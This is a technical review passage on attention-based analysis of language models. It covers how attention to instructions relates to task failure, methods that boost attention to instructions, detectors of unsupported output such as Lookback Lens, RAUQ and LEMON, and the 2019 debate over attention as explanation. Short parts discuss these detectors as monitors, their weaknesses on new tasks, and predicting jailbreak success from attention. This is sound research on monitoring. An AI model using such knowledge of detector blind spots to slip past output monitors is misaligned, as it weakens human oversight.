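In January 2026, Qi and colleagues studied requirements that should be harmless. They took tasks that a model had already solved and derived five requirements from its successful answer, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then gave the model the same task with those requirements added. SustainScore is the percentage of these tasks that the model still solves.

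The average SustainScore of 21 models across maths, code and questions that need several facts ranged from 64.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 91.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one failed task, Claude had to add up three people's crabs while avoiding the word "metal" and writing at least 18 sentences. It correctly found that they had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

Some of the loss may not come from the requirements. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded maths problems to make them as long as the versions with requirements. Six models solved an average of 94.6% of the reworded problems and 89.4% of those with requirements. The drop from rewording accounts for about half of the total loss, though they call it negligible.

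To see what happens inside the models, they defined a Constraint Attention Score. For one head at one generation step, let $\mathcal{T}$ be the smallest set of tokens that together receive at least half of the attention, $S$ the constraint tokens, and $N$ the number of tokens in the context. The head's score is

$$c = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap S| \,/\, |\mathcal{T}|}{|S| \,/\, N}$$

Suppose the context has 100 tokens and the constraint takes up 10 of them. If the smallest set holding half the attention has 8 tokens, and 2 of those belong to the constraint, the score is

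$$\frac{2/8}{10/100} = \frac{0.25}{0.10} = 2.5$$

Constraint tokens are then 2.5 times as common among the most-attended tokens as in the whole context. Each generation step's score is the average over all heads in the last four layers.

On maths tasks with seven models, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most generation steps, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints may interfere with the reasoning. They compare average curves and don't report an AUROC, so the result doesn't show how well the score would separate individual failures from successes.

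Unlike a sum of attention weights, the score can change sharply while the weight on a constraint token stays the same. Suppose a five-token rule in a 100-token context includes the token "price", and a head gives 0.51 of its attention to a sink and 0.20 to "price". The sink alone holds more than half the attention, so the score is 0. If only the sink's weight falls to 0.49, the smallest set holding at least half the attention becomes the sink and "price", and the score rises from 0 to $0.5/0.05 = 10$.

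The score also tends to rise as the answer gets longer. If the context in the worked example grows from 100 to 400 tokens and the same 8 tokens still hold half the attention, the score rises from 2.5 to 10. Qi and colleagues found that the scores for both successes and failures rose during generation, and part of that rise may come from this division. They controlled for the length of the prompt but not the length of the answer. If failed answers tend to be longer, their scores would be higher at the same relative point in the answer, even if the heads behaved identically.

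### Why the direction may differ

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) also studies how models follow instructions but measures success differently. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. When reasoning made a model follow the instruction less well, its attention to the constraint was generally lower while it wrote the answer.

| Study | Constraint | Failure | Attention to the constraint in failures |
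|---|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | name or property that determines the answer | wrong fact | lower |
| *When Thinking Fails* | instruction about the answer | instruction not followed | lower |
| Rana | ban on one word | model uses the word | about the same |
| Qi and colleagues | requirement added to a solvable task | task not solved | higher |

The conflict most plausibly arises from different definitions of failure. An answer can meet a length requirement and still contain a wrong sum. When Qi and colleagues required up to 16 keywords in maths answers, models met the requirement over 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the failed solutions therefore probably included the required keywords. High attention to the keyword requirement would be unsurprising in such answers and might even have helped the models comply.

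The link between attention to a constraint and success may also depend on the constraint's role in the task. A model needs information about a player to find the player's birth year, so attention to the name helps. A style rule doesn't help with arithmetic, and because attention weights sum to 1, more weight on the rule leaves less for the numbers.

These explanations are hypotheses, and so are the other entries in this table.

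| Possible reason for the conflict | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Failure means breaking the constraint in one study and failing the task in the other | Label every maths answer for both, and compare all four combinations |
| The constraint supplies a needed fact in one study and competes with the task in the other | In the same maths problems, measure attention to the given numbers and to the style rule separately |
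| SAT Probe uses every layer, the Constraint Attention Score only the last four | Compute both measures over both sets of layers on the same answers |
| One measurement precedes the answer, the others run through all of it | Compare only the pass before the first answer token |
| One score uses raw weights, the other divides by the constraint's share of the context | Recompute the maths result without the division |
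| Failed solutions are longer | Match successes and failures for answer length |

The last two tests should be run first, since they only require recalculating scores from the saved weights. If the gap disappears, the conflict is partly an artefact of measurement. A stronger design would sample many answers to the same maths prompt and compare the right ones with the wrong ones, so that problem difficulty and prompt length are the same for both.

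Length also complicates the result in *When Thinking Fails*. Written reasoning adds text that takes up some of the attention, so the constraint's share can fall even if its match with the query hasn't changed. Attention to the constraint is therefore likely to fall after reasoning whether the answer succeeds or fails, so a useful test has to compare answers that reasoning harmed with answers it didn't.

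Rana's study is the closest of the four to the repair shop's rule. For strongly favoured words, the average attention weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both failures and successes, so it would work no better as an alarm than the weight on the forbidden word.

### Low attention when the answer is elsewhere

Even for factual questions, attention to the constraint can fall without harm if the prompt contains another source for the answer. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) 1,209 factual questions, with and without a passage written by GPT-4 to contain the answer exactly once. When the passage was present, the average length of the largest 5% of attention contributions from the question's subject fell from 9.0 to 5.6 in Llama-2 and from 72.6 to 10.7 in Phi-2.

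They then blocked attention from the last position to the subject. With the passage present, the probability of the predicted answer fell by less than 5%. Blocking attention to the answer in the passage reduced it by about 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. So the last position made little direct use of the subject once the answer was available nearby. (Information about the subject could still have reached it through other tokens.)

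An operator who sets up an alarm on questions without passages could therefore see it go off more often after adding a search tool, even though the answers are likely to improve. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test an alarm, so the size of this effect is unknown. The repair shop would face the same risk if it added a price list or repeated its rule later in the prompt, because attention might move to the new text.

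### Raising attention to instructions

If low attention causes models to break instructions, raising it should improve compliance. Two teams tried this in 2025 by changing the products inside each head before the softmax. Adding $\log M$ to the product of every instruction token multiplies its unnormalised weight by $M$. If the instruction had a share $s$ of the head's attention, its new share is

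$$s' = \frac{Ms}{Ms + 1 - s}$$

SpotLight, the method in *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), chooses $M$ separately for each head and position. It sets a target share, usually 0.10, and uses $M = 0.10/s$ wherever the share $s$ is below that target. InstABoost, the method in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), uses the same $M$ everywhere. SpotLight raises the share far more than InstABoost does in heads that give the instruction almost no attention. Only InstABoost raises the share in heads where it is already above the target.

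| Original share in a head | SpotLight, target 0.10 | InstABoost, $M = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The share of prompts with every instruction met rose in all seven models, for example from 42% to 51% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 49% to 55% in Qwen2.5 72B. They report an average relative improvement of 26%, but the figures in their table average 18%. The 26% matches the gain of the smallest model alone.

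SpotLight also reduced the loss of accuracy in long conversations. With instructions given only at the start, accuracy fell over five turns by an average of 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it. This fits the idea that an instruction loses influence as other text takes up more of the attention.

In a demonstration similar to the shop's case, Qwen2.5 7B was told not to discuss investments but answered with Bitcoin and Ethereum anyway. Its attention to the instructions was low, and it complied when SpotLight was used. But one example doesn't show how often this works for bans. Boosting attention to the shop's rule would also boost attention to the word "price", which might make a violation more likely if the priming reading is true.

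Raising attention can also help a model solve a task. On HotpotQA, a test where each question comes with ten paragraphs, Venkateswaran and Contractor boosted attention to the facts needed for the answer. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose in every model they tested, for example from 54% to 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. This agrees with the result on factual questions, although a user would have to know which facts matter before boosting attention to them.

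The gains depended on the kind of instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues ran both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with these average success rates:

| Instruction concerns | Instruction alone | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| an emotion to express | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| a persona to adopt | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| answering questions correctly | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| avoiding toxic language | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

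Extra attention made the model express the requested emotion far more often, but it didn't help with question answering or toxicity. The toxicity figures have a margin of error of about 0.1, so the small losses there may be due to chance. Each team found its own method better overall, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Guardieiro and colleagues also measured whether the answer still addressed the question. When the model had to sound sad and define art, SpotLight with a target of 0.2 produced a sad definition. At 0.4 the model wrote only about its sadness. It followed the instruction but failed the task, much as in the maths failures, and here the experimenters caused the failure by raising attention. InstABoost kept the answers relevant even at $M = 19$, perhaps because it has little effect on heads that give the instruction almost no weight.

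The same tradeoff appears with refusals. As Venkateswaran and Contractor raised the target, models refused more harmful requests but also answered fewer harmless ones. At very high targets, the text became incoherent. More attention to an instruction can therefore increase compliance while making the output less useful. A model might ignore the instruction when it gives it too little attention and ignore the question when it gives the instruction too much. More attention could then accompany either better or worse results, as observed, depending on where the model starts and which failure the researcher counts.

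An experimenter could test whether excess attention caused the maths failures by lowering the attention to the added requirements, with an $M$ below 1, and rerunning the problems that the model got wrong. If excess attention was the cause, the model should solve more of them, and an equally large reduction on other text in the prompt should have less effect. If nothing changes, the high scores were probably a by-product of something else, such as answer length.

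The improvements from boosting don't prove that low attention caused the original failures. A feed-forward layer can push strongly towards a forbidden word while attention to the rule is normal, and extra attention might still outweigh that push. Both methods also change every layer and head at once. When Venkateswaran and Contractor changed a single head in a single layer, or all the heads of one layer, Llama 3.1 8B often did worse than with no change.

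### What a fixed alarm can rest on

Low attention to a constraint can be a reliable warning that the output may fail where someone has measured that relation with the same model, the same kind of constraint and the same way of summarising the attention heads. The factual questions come closest to meeting this standard, but the detector tested on them was a trained probe, not a single threshold on average attention.

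An attention-based alarm can do worse than guessing if the operator decides by intuition whether low or high attention signals failure, or copies that choice from a different task. For example, ranking tokens from lowest to highest attention might give an AUROC of 0.70 in one setting. If the relation is exactly reversed in another setting, the same ranking gives 0.30 there, and the operator would tend to check the good answers first.

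The repair shop would need its own examples. If one reply in 200 breaks the rule, collecting 100 violations takes about 20,000 replies, so the shop would probably have to write test conversations that are likely to make the assistant name a price. It should choose the attention measure before looking at the results, then compare violations with acceptable replies at similar positions in the answer, because attention shares change as the context grows. Attention would be worth including in the alarm only if it improved on the token's probability and the constraint score in conversations that the shop hadn't used for tuning. The shop would have to repeat the test if it changed the model, rewrote the rule or added a price list.

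## Attention maps as detectors of unsupported output

Suppose the repair shop drops its rule and puts a price list in the prompt instead. According to the list, a standard repair costs 120 dollars, but the assistant still answers "The repair costs about 90 dollars". This answer breaks no rule, but the text in the prompt doesn't support it. Researchers call this error a contextual hallucination.

Most attention-based detectors target this error. They rely on the idea that the model has to attend to the list to copy a price from it, so a price generated while the heads attend elsewhere is suspect. These detectors work to some extent, but they also work on questions that come with no source text, which this idea can't explain.

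### From a map to a few numbers

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the average weight that a head gives to a prompt token with the average weight it gives to a token of the answer so far. With $N$ prompt tokens and $t-1$ output tokens, the two averages are

$$\bar A_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i, \qquad \bar A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} A_j$$

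and the lookback ratio of the head is

$$LR = \frac{\bar A_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar A_{\text{prompt}} + \bar A_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and the model chose "90" after writing "The repair costs about". If a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the prompt and 0.40 to those four output tokens, the average per token is 0.03 for the prompt and 0.10 for the output, so the ratio is $0.03/0.13 \approx 0.23$. This is low for a head that spends most of its attention on the prompt. The ratio also depends on the position in the answer. If the head keeps the same 60–40 split when the answer is 40 tokens long, the average output token receives 0.01 and the ratio rises to 0.75.

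Lookback Lens averages the lookback ratio of each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads over a stretch of text. A logistic regression then uses these averages to estimate whether the source supports that stretch.

*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) uses only the attention weights on the source passage, leaving out those on the instructions and the question. Its simplest feature is the sum of these weights. The other three measure how widely a head spreads its weights, how similar their pattern is to those of the other heads in the layer, and how far that pattern is from the layer's average.

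Matys and colleagues also take each token's attention weights from the following pass. The pass that chose "90" would have had exactly the same weights if the software had drawn "120", the correct price, so those weights can't be used to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The next pass has "90" in its input, so its weights might be usable for this. The argument is sound, but they don't report how much using the next pass improves detection.

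A different signal is attention to the token just before. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, asked Llama-3.1-8B what Henry VIII holds in his portrait, and it wrote "falcon" (the reference answer is gloves and a dagger). One head in layer 29 had attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, and its weight dropped sharply at "falcon". Their method, RAUQ, picks the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then computes a running confidence

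$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $a_i$ is the selected head's weight from token $i$ to the token before it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. For base models $\alpha$ is 0.2. If "90" has a probability of 0.42 and the confidence at "about" was 0.5, a weight of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.32 and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.12. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer and reports the highest average among the middle layers.

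SinkProbe, Binkowski and colleagues' detector, sorts each head's sink scores and keeps the largest few, without recording which tokens they belong to. LEMON summarizes the attention map the least. It treats the map as a network of tokens joined by attention weights, discards weights below 0.1, and learns from the rest.

| Detector | What it takes from the map | Text behind each score in the tests |
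|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | average weight on prompt tokens against output tokens | a marked span, or a window of 8 tokens |
| AggTruth | total weight on the passage, or its pattern | a window of 8 tokens |
| RAUQ | weight on the preceding token, one head per layer | the whole answer |
| SinkProbe | largest sink scores | the whole answer |
| LEMON | all weights above 0.1 | a window of 8 tokens |

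The right-hand column shows a problem for a per-token trace. LEMON can in principle score every token, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues merged output tokens into groups of eight in their hallucination tests. One group could contain "The repair costs about 90 dollars", so an alarm wouldn't single out "90". RAUQ gives each token a value, but it needs the finished answer to choose its attention heads. This is easy to fix, since the average result hardly changed when Vazhentsev and colleagues chose one head per layer in advance, using 100 examples per task.

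### Familiar tasks and new ones

For Lookback Lens, Llama-2-7B-Chat summarized 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail news articles and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions using documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts, and it agreed with human judgment 97% of the time in a check of 70 summaries. About half of the summaries contained something unsupported.

Chuang and colleagues compared their detector with probes on the model's hidden states and with text-based classifiers, which judge whether the answer follows from the source. The table gives AUROC after a change of task. The larger text classifier had already been trained on about 731,000 annotated examples.

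| Detector | Marked spans: questions to summaries | Marked spans: summaries to questions | Windows: questions to summaries | Windows: summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Larger text classifier | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Text classifier trained on the same data | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

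A marked span is a stretch of output that is either wholly supported or wholly unsupported. Someone has to find its boundaries first, so a live monitor can use only the windows. The best score on windows is 0.66, which is better than guessing, but an operator relying on it would miss many errors or check many good answers.

On the task it was trained for, the hidden-state probe scored much higher than Lookback Lens in windows, with 0.97 against 0.87 on questions and 0.95 against 0.85 on summaries. The probe's window scores are somewhat suspect because windows mix supported and unsupported text and should be harder than marked spans, where the same probe reached only 0.91 and 0.83. If windows from one answer ended up in both the training and the test half, the probe could have recognized the answer instead of the error.

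Matys and colleagues reran Lookback Lens with their own prompt and new datasets. They trained on Natural Questions and tested on two sets of summaries, then trained on CNN/Daily Mail and tested on two sets of questions. These are the AUROC values for Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | Questions to XSum | Questions to CNN/Daily Mail | Summaries to HotPotQA | Summaries to Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
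| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| AggTruth sum, selected heads | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| AggTruth sum, all heads | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Lookback Lens performed close to chance when transferred from summaries to questions, although it scored 0.66 on that transfer in the original test. It may transfer poorly because it averages attention over the whole prompt, so changing the instructions changes every ratio. AggTruth is designed to avoid this, and its lead on questions doesn't depend on which attention heads it uses.

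Its lead on summaries depends on how the heads are selected. The researchers tried several ways of selecting them and report the one that did best across the test sets, but an operator couldn't know in advance which one that would be. With all heads, the score on XSum falls from 0.67 to 0.58, below that of Lookback Lens.

Across the other three models in the study, neither attention nor hidden states were consistently better. For Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states from layer 24 scored 0.86 on HotPotQA after training on summaries, compared with 0.77 for the best AggTruth variant. For Gemma-2-9B, last-layer hidden states scored 0.32 on the same test, which means they mostly ranked good and bad answers in the wrong order.

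Vazhentsev and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained seven detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to every dataset except one, then tested them on the one left out. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), is how much the average quality of the answers improves when the operator discards the most uncertain ones, up to half of them. It is scaled so that random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1.

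Lookback Lens averaged 0.50 across ten datasets when it was trained on the same dataset it was tested on, and 0.17 when it wasn't. On German–English translation, its score fell from 0.61 to −0.02. The hidden-state detector with the best in-domain score fell from 0.51 to 0.22, so the drop isn't limited to attention-based detectors. RAUQ, which has no classifier to train, scored 0.43 in both comparisons, lower than the trained detectors on familiar data but much higher on unfamiliar data.

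### Moving a detector to another model

A classifier with 1,024 inputs can't be applied directly to Llama-2-13B, which has 1,600 heads. Chuang and colleagues ran the larger model on the smaller one's answers and fitted a linear regression that predicts the 7B ratios from the 13B ratios. They could then use the predicted ratios as inputs to the original classifier. This method needs no new labels, but it requires both models and a set of shared texts.

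On marked spans, the converted 7B detector scored 0.81 on new questions, well below the 0.93 of a detector trained on the 13B model. In windows the gap was smaller, 0.62 against 0.64, but even the 13B detector's score was low.

The two models come from one family. The heads of unrelated models don't correspond, even when the models have the same number of them. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and both wrote that a restaurant in Santa Barbara opens from Monday to Sunday, although the source listed it as closed on Mondays. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the two models' lookback ratios head by head. The correlation was 0.04 at the word "Sunday" and never exceeded 0.19 across 104 unsupported words that both models wrote.

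This isn't surprising, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If someone swapped heads 3 and 17 and the corresponding blocks of the output matrix, the layer would compute the same function, but a classifier trained to use head 17 would now get input from the wrong head. LEMON's score is designed not to depend on the order of heads within each layer. It also doesn't rely on absolute layer numbers, but this is an approximation, because the order of layers affects what a transformer computes.

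Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a benchmark of summaries, answers and business descriptions written from supplied data. On models left out of training, Lookback Lens and hidden-state probes averaged about 0.51. Matching similar heads first raised Lookback Lens's score to 0.57, below the 0.60 for token probabilities alone and the 0.69 for LEMON. A version of LEMON that depended on head order scored 0.59. The training data included all three kinds of writing, so the test covered new models but not new kinds of writing.

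In a second test, the same trained monitors scored ten other models' answers on a different task, factual questions without source text. The monitors averaged 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities. Each of the ten test sets had at most 100 examples, and token probabilities did better than LEMON on Phi-4-mini.

LEMON has also been tested on jailbreaks, where it used only the prompt to predict whether the model would comply with a harmful request. One version averaged 0.65 on left-out models. A simpler rule, which treats low attention to the system prompt or other instruction tokens as a sign of a successful attack, averaged 0.59 and fell below 0.50 on two of the six models. Every request carried the same attack suffix, so the result is little evidence of how well LEMON would work on other kinds of attack.

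### How much attention adds

These studies treat hidden states and attention as alternatives. Neither Chuang et al. nor Matys et al. report a classifier that uses both, so an operator who already has a hidden-state probe can't learn from their results what attention would add. Token probabilities are easier to compare because two detectors build on them.

| Test | Token probabilities or entropy | With attention | Measure |
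|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ, Llama-3.1-8B, twelve datasets | 0.370 | 0.413 | PRR |
| RAUQ, four base models | 0.710 | 0.716 | AUROC |
| RAUQ, two instruction-tuned models | 0.365 | 0.379 | PRR |
| LEMON, six left-out models | 0.645 | 0.694 | AUROC |

The baseline for RAUQ on base models is perplexity, which averages the log-probabilities of the tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues also report a version of RAUQ without attention, which scores only 0.330 on the twelve datasets. With nothing in place of attention, the confidence of earlier tokens carries over at nearly full strength and blurs the signal. Attention looks twice as valuable when compared with this version as it does when compared with perplexity, but an operator would use perplexity instead because it is simpler and better.

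The gain in AUROC is small and not universal. On summaries by Qwen-2.5-7B, RAUQ scored lower than perplexity (0.629 against 0.661). For instruction-tuned models, RAUQ uses the entropy of the next-token distribution instead of the probability and sets $\alpha$ to 0.9, so the attention term has a weight of only 0.1. The shop's chat assistant would fall into this group, so a change in attention could barely change its score.

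LEMON's comparison is more favourable to attention. The 0.645 comes from a monitor trained on token probabilities without attention, while the 0.60 comes from raw probabilities with no such training. About half of LEMON's lead over raw probabilities therefore comes from training a monitor to use those probabilities. A version of LEMON that received attention without probabilities scored 0.656, so combining the two works better than using either alone. Adding attention to the probabilities raises the score by about 0.05, similar to what SAT Probe added to confidence on factual questions.

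### What the detectors may have learned

Some results fit the idea that a model produces unsupported text when it attends too little to its source. Matys and colleagues found that on most datasets, a majority of heads put more attention on the source passage when the passage supported the output.

In Lookback Lens, a higher ratio counts towards supported text for some heads and against it for others, so the classifier doesn't simply measure how much the model attended to the source. Using only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave an AUROC of 0.75 on marked summaries. The 100 most negative gave 0.74, and the 100 largest regardless of sign gave 0.83. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads help keep an answer consistent with itself.

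Lookback ratios can also be used for detection when the prompt contains no source text. Binkowski and colleagues trained a classifier on them for TriviaQA, where the prompt contains a question but no passage, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.87 on four models. LEMON also succeeded on factual questions, though it was trained only on text with a source. These detectors probably pick up something more general than the use of a source, perhaps uncertainty about what to write next.

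That would also explain one kind of error they miss. Vazhentsev and colleagues looked at wrong answers that RAUQ had rated as safe and found that most repeated common misconceptions. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of a false claim may write it without any sign of uncertainty.

Answer length and token position may also explain why attention predicts errors. The passage's share of attention tends to fall as an answer grows, so if errors are more common late in an answer, the sum of weights on the passage will predict them. Matys and colleagues added the passage's share of the total text as a feature to address this, but they don't report results with and without it.

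Sink scores aren't free of length either. Consider a head that divides its attention equally among all the tokens it can see. Its largest sink score belongs to the first token and equals

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T}\frac{1}{u}$$

which is 0.09 for a text of 50 tokens and 0.03 for one of 200. A classifier could use this to tell long answers from short ones. Real heads are rarely so even, and a strong sink makes the score less sensitive to length, but the cue doesn't disappear just because the feature ignores token positions.

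Binkowski and colleagues propose sinks themselves as the common signal behind several detectors. In one case the link is exact. An earlier method used the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the attention map, and because tokens can't attend forwards, these turn out to be

$$\lambda_i = s_i - A_{ii}$$

where $s_i$ is the sink score of token $i$ and $A_{ii}$ the weight it gives to itself. Another method averages the logarithms of the $A_{ii}$, which fall when tokens give more of their attention to a sink. For Lookback Lens the connection is looser. A sink in the answer lowers the ratio because it draws weight from the prompt, while a sink in the prompt raises it even if the model makes no use of the source.

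SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of four models and seven datasets. Its AUROC was on average only about 0.01 higher than that of lookback ratios, and the standard deviation between test rounds was often larger than that. Close scores are expected if the methods measure much the same thing, but they don't prove that the other classifiers use sinks. All the methods compared with SinkProbe were also attention-based, and each classifier was trained and tested on the same dataset.

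Apart from the start marker, the tokens that produced the top sink scores were mostly spaces, punctuation and markers of the answer's format. Format markers in particular could let a classifier learn patterns specific to a dataset. For example, if a model tends to omit the usual marker when it goes wrong on a maths problem, the classifier can learn to detect the omission, which will be of no use in ordinary conversation.

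Such habits would help explain why the detectors do worse on new data. On Llama-2's summaries, AggTruth scored 0.89 in validation on CNN/Daily Mail articles and 0.71 on XSum. A hidden-state probe's score fell from 0.98 to 0.70. Both collections consist of news articles, so even a modest change of material lowered the scores considerably.

### Why a warning sign need not be a cause

Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 conversations, the customer asks about a repair that isn't on the shop's price list. Heads that would normally find the price have nothing to match, so more of their attention goes to the answer itself and the lookback ratio is usually low. With no price to copy, the assistant also tends to guess. These invented numbers show what the shop might then record.

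| Conversations | Low ratio | High ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Price missing | 180 replies, 144 unsupported (80%) | 20 replies, 16 unsupported (80%) |
| Price listed | 80 replies, 4 unsupported (5%) | 720 replies, 36 unsupported (5%) |
| All | 260 replies, 148 unsupported (57%) | 740 replies, 52 unsupported (7%) |

Within each of the upper rows, the ratio makes no difference. In the bottom row, a low ratio looks like an excellent warning, and a detector that used only the ratio would have an AUROC of 0.80, higher than most of the results on new tasks. But the missing price causes both the low ratio and the guess. Adding the price to the list would help, while forcing the heads to attend to a list without it wouldn't.

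The shop could notice this by splitting its conversations the way the table is split, but in practice the common cause may be something nobody has recorded, such as how often a price appeared in the training data.

When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights in RAUQ with gradient-based scores, the average PRR on seven datasets fell from 0.444 to 0.440. Detection evidently didn't depend on the attention weights themselves.

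A detector can improve a model's output even if the features it uses don't cause the errors. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one that Lookback Lens rated highest, and repeated this until the answer was complete. The share of XSum summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The software only chose among texts that the model had already written and changed no attention weights. For a repair missing from the list, it might keep "Please call us for a price" and discard "about 90 dollars". That choice would be just as good if the low ratio accompanied the guess without causing it.

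## Experiments that change attention weights

A detector can succeed even if its attention features have no effect on the output. To test whether attention weights affect the output, an experimenter has to change them, leave the rest of the model alone and see what the model produces. Two teams did this in 2019 and concluded that attention is a poor explanation of a model's decisions. A third team replied the same year that the experiments hadn't proved this.

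Most of the models in this dispute are simpler than a transformer. They are recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a running vector as they go. The usual type, a BiLSTM, reads in both directions, so its vector $h_t$ at position $t$ can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a small classifier turns the average into a prediction:

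$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ are the attention weights, $\theta$ contains the classifier's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ converts the result to probabilities. Each text has one row of attention weights, and the classifier is the only step after attention.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models with attention to classify texts, answer questions and compare pairs of sentences. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction.

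They compared attention with two other measures. Gradients estimate how strongly a tiny change to a word would move the prediction, and leave-one-out scores measure how far the prediction moves when the word is removed. They compared rankings of the words using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The table gives averages for four of the tasks.

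| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews classed as negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Forum posts classed as baseball, not hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records classed as acute anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The right-hand column comes from a model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, so the vector at "waste" contains only "waste". Agreement is much higher in that column. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the recurrent network lowers agreement by mixing the words before the attention layer weighs them.

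Long texts contain many unimportant words whose ranking is arbitrary, which could lower $\tau$. But the same noise should affect any pair of measures, and leave-one-out scores agreed better with gradients than with attention, with $\tau$ higher by more than 0.2 on average.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a different objection that Neely and colleagues raised in 2021. Low agreement with another measure counts against attention only if that measure is nearly right, and they found little agreement among a range of attribution methods. The table shows that attention and gradients can't both rank the words correctly, but not which of them is wrong.

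### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, keeping the vectors $h_t$ fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often small, even when one word had received most of the attention.

They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For one alternative set $\tilde\alpha$, the search is

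$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of attention weights. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no attended word in common. The total variation distance (TVD) measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved. Jain and Wallace allowed a TVD of up to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, and for many texts they still found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum.

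For one negative film review, the model's original attention weights highlighted "waste", and it predicted 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. The prediction stayed at 0.01 when the weights were changed to highlight "was" instead. Someone who saw only the changed weights might conclude that "was" made the review negative.

Hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Moving attention away from the original words did change the predictions for these records, probably because those predictions depended on a few telltale words.

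### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a more lenient test. The weights had to identify only the important inputs to the attention layer, not the important words in the text. In trained classifiers for review ratings and Yahoo questions, with five or ten classes, they set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

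Removing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights were usually close in size. But the predicted class seldom changed. One group of recurrent models assigned attention weights to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing neither the largest weight nor a random one changed the class.

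A little algebra makes this less surprising. Let $o$ be the attention layer's output and $v_i$ the vector at position $i$. Removing that position and rescaling the other weights changes the output by

$$o' - o = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(o - v_i)$$

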